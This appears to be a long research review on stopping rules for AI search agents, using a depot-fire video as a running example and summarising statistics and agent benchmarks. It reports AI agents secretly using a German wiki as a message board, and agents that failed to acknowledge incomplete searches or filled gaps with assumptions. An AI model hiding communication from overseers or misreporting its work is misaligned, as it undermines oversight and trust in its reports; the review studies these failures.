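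The problem was visible in the logs but not in the final reports. Across this and three other questions, 86% of the reports passed review by another AI model, and most human reviewers found no major error in 31 of a sample of 40. The logs showed that the groups started with nearly identical results, which diverged as the groups chose which models to try next. The groups then picked reports that suited their assigned beliefs even better.

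Miao and colleagues propose comparing a reported result with the results of all the acceptable analyses that agents can produce. Their m-value is the share of those analyses whose results are at least as extreme as the reported one. A low m-value suggests that the reported result was selected, but a high one doesn't show that the result is right, since most of the analyses could share a flaw.

The traditional safeguard is to register a plan in advance. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that this works poorly when a researcher can run the model before registering anything. It also works poorly when an agent's evidence is already online, because the agent can look at it first. The terms of reference for the depot video are still worth writing, but they can't prove that nobody had looked at the evidence beforehand.

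The harness should therefore log every query and result automatically, including the fruitless ones, so that the agent can't choose what gets recorded. The log should show when the agent added each explanation, and which evidence it set aside and why. Reviewers can then reconstruct the stopping rule if they think it matters, or recalculate the likelihood ratios from the full set of results if they don't.

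The agent should also log the wording of its queries. Suppose a search for "drone hits depot" would turn up a matching post 95% of the time after a real strike and 80% of the time after any other large fire. Finding such a post then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. A reviewer who saw only the post could not work that out.

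## Deciding to stop when nothing has been found

Finding nothing is evidence that what the agent searched for doesn't exist, and the evidence is stronger if the search was likely to find it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a second person posted a video of the depot fire, and the agent's search would find such a video 80% of the time. In 100 such cases, a second video exists in 50, and the search misses it in 10 of those. The search also finds nothing in the 50 cases without a second video. After a failed search, the chance that a second video exists is therefore 10 in 60, or about 17%. If the search would have found such a video only 10% of the time, the chance would fall only to about 47%.

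The failed search is much weaker evidence against the fire itself than against a second video. Suppose the agent was 83% sure that the depot burned and thought that 60% of such fires would lead someone else to post a video, which together give the 50% chance that a second video exists. The failed search lowers the probability of the fire only to 72%. Even a perfect search that found nothing would lower it only to 67%, because many real fires produce no second video. The agent would learn more by looking for something that nearly every depot fire leaves behind, such as burn marks on a clear satellite image.

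A second, independent search with an 80% chance of success would lower the chance that the video exists from 16.7% to 3.8%. Repeating the same query does much less, because it will probably fail for the same reason. For example, if the captions are in a language the agent didn't search in, the repeat might find only 5% of the videos that the first run missed, which would lower the chance only to 16.0%. A query in the local language that found half of them would lower it to 9.1%. Agents often continue to query a source that keeps returning nothing. An agent that counted ten identical failures as independent would put the chance at about one in ten million.

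### The search for Air France 447

Air France flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* how they mapped where the wreck might be after four searches had failed. The French accident investigators (BEA) had worked out that it lay within 40 nautical miles of the plane's last known position. The analysts spread 75,000 points over this area, using data from earlier crashes and the drift of recovered bodies.

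After each failed search, they multiplied the weight of each point by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there. They then rescaled the weights to add up to 1:

$$\text{new } w_n = \frac{(1-d_n)\,w_n}{\sum_m (1-d_m)\,w_m},$$

where $w_n$ is the weight of point $n$ and $d_n$ is the chance of detecting a wreck at that point. Weight moves away from areas that the search covered well and towards the rest of the map.

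The detection chances were partly guesswork. The analysts capped the sensors' chances at 90%, because manufacturers and operators tend to give optimistic estimates. Aircraft and ships had also searched for almost six days before finding any floating debris. That delay seemed so unlikely that the analysts put a 70% probability on the search having been ineffective for reasons they didn't know.

Two ships had spent 31 days listening for the underwater beacons on the plane's two flight recorders. The analysts gave each beacon an 80% chance of surviving the crash, and gave the ships a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within range. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 92%. If they always survived or failed together, it was only 72%, because the second beacon was no help when the first one failed. The analysts settled on 77%.

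A new search found the wreck in April 2011 after a week, in an area where the ships had already listened for the beacons. The BEA recovered one of the beacons, which gave no signal even with a charged battery, so both had probably failed. The ships would very likely have heard working beacons, according to *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014). Stone and colleagues had doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map that assumed both had failed, and the wreck lay in a high-probability part of that map. Welsh points out in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had treated the area as cleared.

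A simplified example shows why the assumption about the beacons matters. Suppose the wreck is equally likely to be in area A or area B. Searchers first listen from ships in A, where they would hear working beacons 90% of the time if the wreck were there. They then search B with sonar that detects 90% of wrecks, and both searches fail.

| | Chance of A, beacons sure to work | Chance of A, beacons may be dead | Chance that beacons are dead |
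|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| After silence in A | 9% | 25% | 38% |
| After finding nothing in B | 50% | 76% | 65% |

When the map allows for dead beacons, the failure in B is evidence that the first search didn't work. Stone and colleagues concluded that they should have calculated the probabilities of beacon failure and location together, as in the last two columns.

An agent that finds nothing anywhere should likewise doubt its search tool. It can test the tool by searching for something it knows exists, such as another video from the same region and day. The sonar had passed a similar test by picking up objects as small as oil drums. If the agent's tool misses the known video, not finding a second video of the depot is little evidence that none exists.

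### Estimating what two searches missed

Sometimes the agent needs a complete list, such as every post that shows the fire. Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, estimates the length of that list from the overlap between two incomplete ones. Suppose one searcher finds 20 posts, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second searcher found half of the first one's posts, so their 15 posts are probably about half of the total:

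$$\hat{N} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30.$$

Together they have found 25 different posts, so about five are missing. Chapman's estimate, which corrects for small numbers, puts the total at 29.5. The uncertainty is large, with an approximate 95% interval running from the 25 posts already found to about 36.

The method assumes that the searchers work independently and that each post is equally easy to find. If another 20 posts are in private channels that neither searcher can open, the true total is 50, but the estimate is still 30. The estimate can also be too low when both searchers can open every post. Suppose there are 20 easy posts, which each searcher finds 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. Each searcher will find about 20 posts, with about 16 in common, so the estimate will be about 24, but the true total is 40.

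Dividing the work has the opposite effect. If one agent searches in English and the other in Arabic, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes this problem in an earlier count of citations. One method found citations by label and the other by name, and authors normally use only one of the two.

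Theodoro used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions were missing from AI agents' logs (*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, 2026). The test system lost records because the software that forwarded them kept going down. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of data problems, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to just under 90%.

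The good results depended on a separate record of what the agents had changed by the end. Both activity logs lost records during the same outages, and with those two logs alone, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the end-state record couldn't show. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time but was barely wider, so the problem couldn't be detected from the output.

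### Sampling what the agent hasn't read

A random sample of the unread documents gives a firmer answer because it doesn't require two independent searches, though it does require reading outside the search results. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that checking the retrieved documents, however carefully, can't establish an upper limit on how many relevant ones are missing. The retrieved documents would look the same whether none or all of the unread ones were relevant.

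Suppose the agent reads $n$ random documents from the unread pile and none is relevant. With 95% confidence, the share of relevant documents in the pile is then at most

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is known as the rule of three. If 5% of the pile were relevant, 59 random documents would all be irrelevant only 4.8% of the time. So if all 59 are irrelevant, we can be about 95% confident that no more than 5% of the pile is relevant. With 299 irrelevant documents, that limit falls to 1%.

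A small share of a large collection can still be a lot of posts. If the agent has found 25 relevant posts and 10,000 remain unread, a sample of 299 with no relevant posts still allows for about 100 missing ones, so the agent may have found only a fifth of the total. It would have to read about 2,600 posts without finding a relevant one to be 95% sure that fewer than ten are missing, and 9,500 to be equally sure that none are.

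The calculation also assumes that the agent recognises a relevant document when it reads one, and it requires a list to sample from. A company's emails or an archive can provide such a list, but the open web can't, and the pages that a search engine returns are not a random sample of the pages it left out.

### Stopping rules in document review

Lawyers looking for evidence in a company's files and researchers looking for every study of a treatment have long had to decide when to stop reading. Software ranks the documents, people read from the top, and the software updates its ranking as they go. The usual target is a level of recall, the share of all relevant documents that the readers have found.

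A common rule is to stop after a fixed number of irrelevant documents in a row, such as 50. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, compared this rule with a statistical test. Their method switches from reading documents in ranked order to drawing them at random from those still unread. It stops when so few of the drawn documents are relevant that the result would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if recall were still below 95%. They also tried applying the test to the documents most recently read in ranked order, treating them as a random sample. They ran each rule 100 times on each of 21 collections from past reviews.

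| Rule | Runs that missed 95% recall | Average reading saved |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after 50 irrelevant documents in a row | 39% | 41% |
| Test on a random sample | 3.3% | 15% |
| Test on ranked documents | 0.95% | 17% |

The simple rule saved more reading largely because it often stopped too early. The test on ranked documents did best, but it has no strict guarantee because it depends on the software ranking relevant documents at least as well as chance. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen also didn't formally correct for running their tests repeatedly.

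Stopping reliably requires the most reading when relevant documents are rare. One collection had 47 relevant documents among 5,999. When the readers had found 45 of them, 5,029 documents were still unread, and the test had to rule out the possibility that three or more of those were relevant. A random sample of the unread documents that turned up nothing relevant would have had to contain about 3,200 documents to rule that out.

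Checking too often can also undermine a sound test. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes teams that sample the unread documents, stop if none is relevant, and otherwise read on and sample again. This is the optional stopping problem from the previous section. If 5% of the unread documents are relevant throughout, a team that draws ten samples of 59 documents has a 39% chance of getting at least one sample with no relevant documents.

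A review team can fix its stopping point in advance. Reviewers first read random documents until they have, say, 14 relevant ones. Other people then carry out the main review, which stops when it has found all 14. A review that had found only 80% of the relevant documents would include all 14 just 4.4% of the time, so the team can be 95% confident of having found at least 80%. If the sample has 30 relevant documents, the review can stop after finding 28 of them, and if it has 158, after finding 135.

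Larger samples often save money, because the last few relevant documents tend to be far down the ranking. For one category of news articles, the most expensive of 100 runs cost 14 times as much with a sample of 14 as with 30. But if only 1% of the documents are relevant, finding the first 14 means reading about 1,400.

Readers can't judge a review's stopping rule if the review doesn't describe it. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews that let software exclude studies automatically, and 57 didn't report their stopping rule.

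### When the decision needs less than everything

An agent checking whether the depot video is old needs to find only one older copy. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, tested a stopping rule based on whether the evidence settles the decision, instead of on recall (the share of relevant studies found). The reviewer combines the studies found so far and stops when the 95% interval for a medical test's accuracy is entirely above or below the required level. On 135 questions about false positive rates, the rule led to the same decision as the full evidence 97% of the time, with only 31% of the relevant studies found. For questions about sensitivity, the figures were 93% and 42%.

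*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) applies a similar idea to patents, where a single earlier document describing the invention can settle the matter. Each irrelevant document lowers the probability that such a document exists, by the same calculation as for the second depot video. Reading stops when the next document no longer seems worth the effort. On test patents, half of which had relevant earlier documents, one version stopped after an average of 3.3 documents and led to the right decision 92% of the time. Lewis and colleagues' rule stopped after 2,148 and always led to the right decision. On these figures, the extra reading is worthwhile only if the effort of reading one document is worth less than about 1/28,000 of the difference in value between a right and a wrong decision.

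The patent rule undervalues further searching, though. It multiplies the chance that the next document settles the matter by the value of perfect information. When the reader expects to find nothing, both numbers include the chance that an earlier document exists, so the rule counts that chance twice. Suppose the depot agent is about to confirm the caption, there is a 2% chance that an older copy exists, and one more search would find an existing copy half the time. That search has a 1% chance of preventing a loss of 9 units, so it is worth 0.09 units, but the patent rule gives 0.0018.

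### Exhaustive searches by AI agents

Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026), in *MExAS*, asked three AI agents to find every relevant document in ten collections covering law, medicine, programming and fact-checking. About 5% of the documents were relevant. For comparison, the researchers had a program make a cheaper model, GPT-6-Luna, read every document. These are the results on random halves of the collections:

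| Agent | Relevant documents found | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 63% | $36 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 70% | $173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | $317 |
| GPT-6-Luna, reading everything | 81% | $29 |

Sol and Astra looked at a small part of each collection, wrote filtering rules, and applied them to the rest. Opus usually divided the documents among dozens of sub-agents. GPT-6-Luna found almost as many relevant documents as Opus at less than a tenth of the cost, but more of the documents it returned were irrelevant.

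The agents mostly recognised relevant documents when they read them. If most of a relevant document's text had appeared in an agent's context, the agent returned it 91% of the time. But the share of relevant documents that Sol and Astra found fell from 80–84% to 48–53% as the collections grew from a tenth of their full size to their full size.

Sol and Astra also didn't acknowledge in their final message that the search was incomplete in 184 of their 200 runs, whereas Opus reported that its results might be incomplete in 72 of 100 runs. Random sampling could have exposed the problem with little extra work. With 5% of documents relevant and 63% of those found, a random sample of 150 of the remaining documents would include at least one missed document about 95% of the time.

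### MessageBoardAuditBench

In 2026, OpenAI's agents secretly used a German wiki as a message board (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). MessageBoardAuditBench, a benchmark from September 2026, tests whether other agents can reconstruct what happened from the wiki's logs. According to *How good are slop-vestigators?*, the benchmark's developers took 40 findings from a human investigation and dropped two that the logs couldn't support. Twelve models investigated with time limits of 10 minutes, 30 minutes and two hours, three times each. Coverage of the remaining 38 findings made up 70% of the score, and the quality of the report's summary the other 30%.

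Claude Opus 5 had the best average score, 51.5%, although all three of its two-hour runs switched partway through to an older model, Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 29% in 10 minutes to 38.8% in 30 minutes and 48.6% in two hours. But GPT-6-Astra and Muse Spark 1.3 did worse with two hours than with 30 minutes. Astra left out some findings when choosing what to include in its report, since its coverage rose by 6 percentage points when the developers asked for a 5,000-word report instead of a 3,000-word one.

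The scoring gave no credit for a match rated 0.5 or lower, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that an agent found half of the findings. Another model, Claude Fable 5.1, graded the reports. Its grades were within 0.1 of the developers' own on 26 of 30 findings, but the developers had seen its grades and adjusted some of theirs. Coverage counts only what the human investigators found, so an agent got no coverage credit for discovering something they had missed.

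The benchmark uses a single incident, so the ranking of models could be different on another one. It also provides little evidence about when agents choose to stop, because the harness prompted them to continue if they tried to finish before using 75% of their time. The agents worked from a fixed set of logs without web access, so they never had to request missing records, which the developers suspect models aren't very good at.

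## Keeping an agent from stopping too early or searching too long

Agents that decide for themselves when to stop often answer before they have enough evidence, and they also keep querying sources that have stopped helping. Telling them to search more thoroughly may fix the first problem but worsen the second, so developers have also tried training, computed warning signs, and rules that the harness enforces.

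### Answering before the evidence is there

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, measured how often search agents answer too soon. Their benchmark, SeekBench, labels every search result for whether it is clear and whether it contains enough information. An answer is premature if the agent never received a result that was both. On seven sets of questions, the rate of premature answers was 63% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, 51% for the same model with examples in its prompt, and 35% for four agents trained to search by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful runs.

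An appendix gives a figure of 76.5% for the trained agents, in a comment on a chart of when they answered, but doesn't explain why this is more than twice the 35% in the main results. The 35% figure is probably safer to quote because it comes with a definition and a breakdown by agent.

In that breakdown, the trained agents' rates range from 23% to 46%. Search-R1 had the lowest rate, but it also failed to answer 19% of the time when it had good evidence, compared with 3% for the untrained model. So training partly replaced one error with the other. Waiting for good evidence helped, since the trained agents were right 32% of the time when they had it and 8% when they had none. Refining a query or following it up led to better evidence fastest, and repeating it barely helped.

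The labels are rough because GPT-4.1-mini assigned them, and it rated each result against the query that produced it, not against the original question. A page that fully answers "where is the depot?" would count as good evidence even if the original question was who set the depot on fire.

Newer models stop early too. In *DOGBENCH*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) had seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, update software documentation after a product change, then audited 1,267 of the resulting edits. In 33% of cases the agent had missed the decisive evidence and filled the gap with a plausible assumption, and in 30% it had stopped at the first page that seemed to need changing and left others out of date. Some agents searched the documentation for a feature, found nothing, and concluded that the feature was undocumented on purpose.

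These faults had no clear relation to the length of the run, because an agent can stop investigating early and then spend a long time writing. A long log is therefore poor evidence of a thorough investigation. (The paper repeats SeekBench's 76.5% without mentioning the lower figure, and two of its authors work for a company that builds documentation agents.)

### Training a model to notice that it knows enough

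Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, trained small models to decide when to stop. They took simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient and looked for points where a single question and its answer raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points. They then replaced that question with another that left the chance below 30%. The models learned to stop after the original conversation and continue after the altered copy, with a written explanation each time. The two conversations are equally long and almost identical, so the models can't rely on length to decide.

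After ordinary fine-tuning, the model became more likely to stop as a conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said. On new pairs of conversations, the untrained model made the right choice 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training on pairs without explanations raised this to 85%. Adding explanations made the model's decisions steadier over the course of a conversation, but accuracy rose only to 66%. On skin disease cases, which were not part of the training set, the full method still did slightly better than stopping after a fixed number of questions, while the untrained model and the ordinary fine-tuned one did worse.

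The medical model had only 3 billion parameters, and a separate model chose the questions, but pairs are still useful for testing a larger agent. For example, a newsroom could take the log of a finished investigation, replace the satellite image that identified the site with one of somewhere else, and see whether the agent still stops.

### One false document

An agent may also stop because it has found something that looks like the answer. *DRNOISE* tests this with 100 tasks. One asks which supplier had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No truthful document names that supplier, so the agent has to work it out from either of two chains of records, for example by matching a vendor directory to certificate dates and arrival times. Each task comes in two versions that differ by one document. The "noisy" version of the supplier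 task adds a short, ordinary-looking text, such as a trade review, that names the wrong supplier.

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

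The four strong models lost between 66 and 88 percentage points. Qwen3-32B lost only 7, but its score was already low. A second research agent, built on GPT-5.4, fell from 70% to 22%.

With the false document present, GPT-5.4 averaged 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and it retrieved a complete chain of records in 16 runs instead of 45. It still found at least one truthful record in all 100 runs with the false document. When the researchers gave the model all the records at once, along with the false document, it got 91 tasks right. So it could usually weigh the evidence correctly, but it often stopped searching before it had collected enough. Early stopping doesn't fully explain the failures, because in two of the three failed runs that the researchers examined in detail, the agent gave the false answer after a search had returned evidence against it.

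GPT-5.4 often switched to the false answer even when the source had little authority. It switched on 84% of the tasks it had solved when the claim came from a trade review, 83% when it came from an official audit report, and 54% when it came from a hedged, anonymous forum post.

A general instruction to verify raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 out of 100, while two verification prompts that distinguished summaries from the underlying records raised it to 67 and 64. Whoever wrote those two prompts knew what the trap was, and the researchers tested them only on GPT-5.4.

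The benchmark is harsh in that the only document that states an answer outright is always wrong. Outside the benchmark, most trade reviews are probably right about things like this, and an agent that trusts them will often save time with little loss of accuracy. For the depot video, the equivalent is a news story that says a drone caused the fire. The story may well be true, but the agent should find out where the reporter got the claim.

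### Why a bigger budget doesn't help

*DRNOISE* also includes a proof about early stopping. Suppose an agent has read the false document and needs three more steps to refute it, and each search completes one step. Before each step there is a 20% chance that the agent stops and gives the false answer. It completes all three with probability 0.8³, or 51%, so it gives the false answer 49% of the time. In general,

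$$P(\text{false answer}) = 1-(1-s)^m,$$

where $s$ is the chance of stopping before each step and $m$ is the number of steps. The budget doesn't appear in the formula. Once the agent can afford the steps it needs, further searches are worthless to it, because an agent that has stopped won't use them.

This is a constructed worst case. A real agent might stop early and still doubt the document, or find the refutation and ignore it. But searches in real investigations often make no progress, which gives the agent more chances to quit. If only half of its searches complete a step, the risk in the same example rises to 70%, even with an unlimited budget. Cutting the chance of stopping from 20% to 5% lowers it to 26%.

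The harness can also reject any answer until the agent has made a minimum number of searches. If each search has a 50% chance of completing a step, an agent that has to make ten will complete at least three steps 95% of the time. A minimum can therefore keep the agent from stopping too early, which a maximum can't do. But the searches have to look for the refutation. An agent that uses all ten to find more copies of the trade review won't complete any steps.

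### Searching on in a source that has failed

Agents that search too long often judge the evidence correctly. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (October 2026), Zhang and colleagues gave agents two-step questions, a budget of eight actions, and a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant paragraphs. The tool failed throughout some runs but recovered after one, two or three failures in others, so giving up on it at the first bad result was also a mistake. After each result, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the agent in the copy whether the result was useful or useless, and then discarded the copy so that the question wouldn't affect the run.

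The agents judged a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. After five such judgments in a row, however, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions and searched until the budget ran out on the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 made five such judgments in a row on 284 questions and answered one of them. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

An agent that always stops at step six can seem to be reacting to failures, because if a tool fails from the start, the run of useless results gets longer with every step. Zhang and colleagues avoid this confusion by comparing runs at the same step. Suppose we compare runs in which the fifth result was useless. If 40% of agents stop when the first four were useless too, and 10% stop when one of the four was useful, the difference, called Δ, is +0.30. An agent that stops by counting steps or watching the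 deadline has a Δ of zero. A negative Δ means that the agent stops more often when it has found something useful, which may be sensible.

The researchers then tried telling the agents more. These are the values of Δ for four open models:

| Change | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Prompt allows answers from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
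| Prompt also states the budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Prompt also states a price per search | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Prompt says to answer after five useless results | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Harness enforces that rule | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Qwen3-8B stopped earlier when it was allowed to answer from memory, but it did so regardless of the evidence. On questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result 55% of the time. The three smaller models waited for the deadline when they were told their budget. Doubling the budget moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth and roughly doubled their calls to a failing tool, with no gain in accuracy. Even when the prompt included a running count of useless results, they didn't use it to decide when to stop.

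Explicit reasoning about costs may work better in other settings. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) report in *Calibrate-Then-Act* that models explored more efficiently when led to weigh the cost of further exploration against their uncertainty. One of their examples is deciding whether to write a test for a piece of code before submitting it.

### Why the enforced rule worked

Under the enforced rule, the agent judges whether each result is useful, and after five useless results in a row the harness removes every action except answering. This makes Δ positive by design, so the informative result is accuracy. Averaged over six patterns of failure, accuracy rose by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. A harness that acted on random signals, issued equally often, did worse.

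Without help, only Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop partly on the evidence. It still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the rule would have applied, but the rule's average gain of 2 points for this model over 100 questions wasn't statistically significant.

The rule is similar to Wald's test but simpler. Suppose that one search index in ten is broken, that a broken index always returns useless results, and that a working one does so 40% of the time. Each useless result then multiplies the odds that the index is broken by 2.5. The probability that it is broken is 63% after three useless results and 92% after five. A single useful result shows that the index works, so the count should restart at zero.

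Five isn't the right number for every tool. It suited tools that recovered within three failures, but when recovery took longer, the rule sometimes stopped the agent just before the tool started working again. For Qwen2.5-7B, stating the budget gave 33% accuracy and the enforced rule only 24%, because this model's main fault was answering too early. Using both gave 38%, and across all the models the combination was never meaningfully worse than either one alone.

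Forcing the agent to answer works for a quiz, where a guess from memory has a fair chance of being right. It would work badly for the depot video, since a model can't remember a fire that happened after its training. In that case, the harness should block the failed source and leave the others available. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar by adding a slower backup search. Without help from the harness, agents didn't become more likely to switch to the backup as failures accumulated. When the harness disabled the main tool after five useless results, switching did follow the evidence in the two models they tested.

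### Stopping when the answer settles

*TASR* (Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives the model one more passage each round and has it answer every time. The system stops when the model repeats its previous answer and that answer's estimated chance of being right is above 25%. The estimate is based on how much higher the model scored the first piece of its answer than the next-best alternative, adjusted using 100 questions with known answers.

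The answer to one question was the title of a 1979 film of a Shakespeare play. After one passage, the model answered *Titus Andronicus*, with an estimate of 30%. After a second, it switched to *The Tempest*, at 81%. It gave the same answer after the third, so the system stopped with the correct answer. A rule that used only the estimate would have stopped in the first round with the wrong film.

The main test scored answers out of 100 by their overlap with the correct wording. The rule scored 57.4 using 3.1 rounds on average, against 54.0 for always using three rounds and 60.5 for always using five. Most of the gain over three rounds came from one overconfident model, Gemma-4-31B. On larger, open collections, the average gain shrank to 0.7 points, and a model with 550 billion parameters mostly tied with the fixed three rounds while using slightly fewer rounds.

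The 25% threshold is far below the 94.4% that the newsroom needs to confirm a caption. The rule estimates when more reading has stopped being useful, so the agent may stop while its answer is still too uncertain to publish. The agent would probably also stop on a false document like those in *DRNOISE*, because such a document can easily produce a confident, stable answer. Kieback and colleagues tested only short factual answers and a fixed list of passages, so their agent never had to write a new query.

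They also compared 381 possible stopping rules and found that results got worse when any one of several signals could end the search. If two independent signals each fire in half of all rounds, at least one fires in 75% of rounds, often before the agent has found the key passage. It is safer to stop only when several signals of sufficient evidence fire together.

### Stopping when the search repeats itself

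A harness can also detect a stalled search without looking at the answer. Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus (2026), in *The Context Gathering Decision Process*, built an "exhaustion gate" that measures how many words each query shares with recent ones and how many of the retrieved passages are new. If the queries stay similar and retrieve few new passages for several rounds, the harness makes the agent answer.

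In a test on questions about software code, this gate cut token use by 39% and improved accuracy. Asking the model whether its search had stalled worked poorly. With cautious wording, the agent kept going and used 159% more tokens than with no gate. With neutral wording, it stopped too early and accuracy fell.

An agent that has to answer at short notice needs a usable record of what it has found. Kausik and colleagues use a separate model call to update a short list of established facts and open questions after each search, and the agent works from that list instead of its full history. On multi-step questions, this raised one simple agent's accuracy from 14% to 26%. When they erased the agents' memory and used the gate without such a record, accuracy fell by 3 points.

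Free text worked better than a form with fixed fields, in which the model often entered "no evidence" for questions that were still open. That entry can mislead an investigator, because it can mean either that a good search found nothing or that nobody has looked yet. All these tests used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model.

In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) studied seven research agents. Most came close to their final accuracy within a few searches, then kept retrieving documents they had already seen. The researchers added a controller, a separate model that receives figures on how many documents are new, how much the latest query differs from the previous one, and how many of the question's requirements the evidence covers. The controller can let the agent continue, stop it, or give it a substantially different query.

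The controller can correct both searching too long and stopping too early. On a set of hard research questions, it cut the average number of searches by 14 and raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. The agent that searched most, Tongyi DeepResearch, went from 78 searches to 34 and from 38% accuracy to 48%. Another agent, which tended to stop too early, searched more under the controller and found 31% of the relevant documents instead of 19%, though its accuracy hardly changed.

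The controller can also make results worse. On another collection, one agent found only 43% of the relevant documents with the controller, compared with 52% without it. The coverage figure helped only when the dataset supplied the list of requirements. When a model had to write the list, most results were better without the figure. This is a reason for a person to write the terms of reference for the depot video.

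A model's estimate of its progress can still be useful after correction. *SeekerGym* (2026) tests how accurately agents estimate the share of relevant material they have gathered, using 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 surveys of machine-learning research. The raw estimates were imperfect, but *SeekerGym* reports that calibrating them against material with known contents gave ranges reliable enough to help decide when to stop.

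### Choosing which draft to keep

Some agents write a draft, check it, repair it and check it again. Suppose each round of repair fixes a wrong draft 30% of the time and spoils a correct one 10% of the time. If the first draft is right 50% of the time, the next four are right 60%, 66%, 70% and 72% of the time, and more rounds will never raise this above 75%. If the first draft is right 90% of the time, one round of repair lowers that to 84%.

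In the 50% case, the exact stopping point matters little after a few rounds, and choosing the right draft matters much more. There is an 88% chance that at least one of the five drafts is correct, compared with 72% for the last one. But the checker that approves bad repairs will often fail to recognise the correct draft too, so choosing a draft may be harder than deciding when to stop.

In Kieback and colleagues' results, the model similarly replaced better answers with worse ones on some questions as it read more. Always reading five passages scored 60.5, while stopping at the earliest round with a correct answer would have scored 65.3, though identifying that round requires the answer key.

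A reasonable precaution is to keep every draft an investigating agent writes together with its supporting evidence, and to let the agent change a conclusion only when it can give a specific reason, such as a new document or a mistake it found in its earlier reasoning. A draft that changes the conclusion without such a reason is just another sample from the same model.

### A layered rule for the depot video

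These parts fit together into a rule with four layers, all of which the harness can enforce:

| Layer | Condition for the depot video | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | To confirm, a probability above 94.4% and evidence about this fire for each of the four links; to deny, a probability below 8.3% | Refuses a verdict until the condition holds |
| Disproof | Searches for older copies, a satellite image from 2 March, and the origin of any statement about the cause | Refuses a verdict until the agent has run them |
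| Exhaustion | Five useless results in a row from one source, or three rounds of similar queries with little new | Closes that source, or demands a different kind of query; if that fails too, refers the video |
| Budget | 40 searches or two hours | Refers the video to a person |

The agent must pass both the sufficiency and disproof layers before it can confirm or deny the caption. It may then continue if another search would be worthwhile. The harness should also reserve perhaps ten of the agent's 40 searches for disproof. Otherwise the agent could use all of them to look for evidence that supports its answer.

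Suppose that after 12 searches the agent has established the location and date, and finds a news story that blames a drone. It gives the caption a 96% probability of being correct and tries to confirm it. The harness blocks this because the agent hasn't traced the story to its source. The story cites the fire service, but the service's website returns five useless pages in a row, so the harness closes that source. The agent then finds that the depot operator's statement mentions missile debris, which lowers the probability to 70%. Three similar queries about the debris bring nothing new, so the harness requires a different approach. The agent tries flight-tracking data and again finds nothing. After 24 searches, the video goes to an editor with the cause still unresolved.

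The exhaustion layer has the best experimental support. Enforced stopping helped Claude Haiku 4.5 and open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the gate for repeated queries helped GPT-4o-mini, and the controller helped most of seven research agents. The evidence for Claude Sonnet 5 is weaker, and none of these experiments included a GPT-6 model. The evidence for the budget layer comes from the same open models, which did well when they knew their deadline and the harness also enforced the rule about useless results.

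The sufficiency layer has narrower support. Training on paired conversations worked for models with at most 3 billion parameters. The test for a settled answer worked mainly for models with 24 to 31 billion parameters, on questions with short answers. The evidence for having an agent search for disproof comes from prompts that alerted one model, GPT-5.4, to the kind of trap it faced. Having the harness require those searches should be more reliable, because models follow stopping instructions loosely, but these experiments didn't test that or the four layers together.

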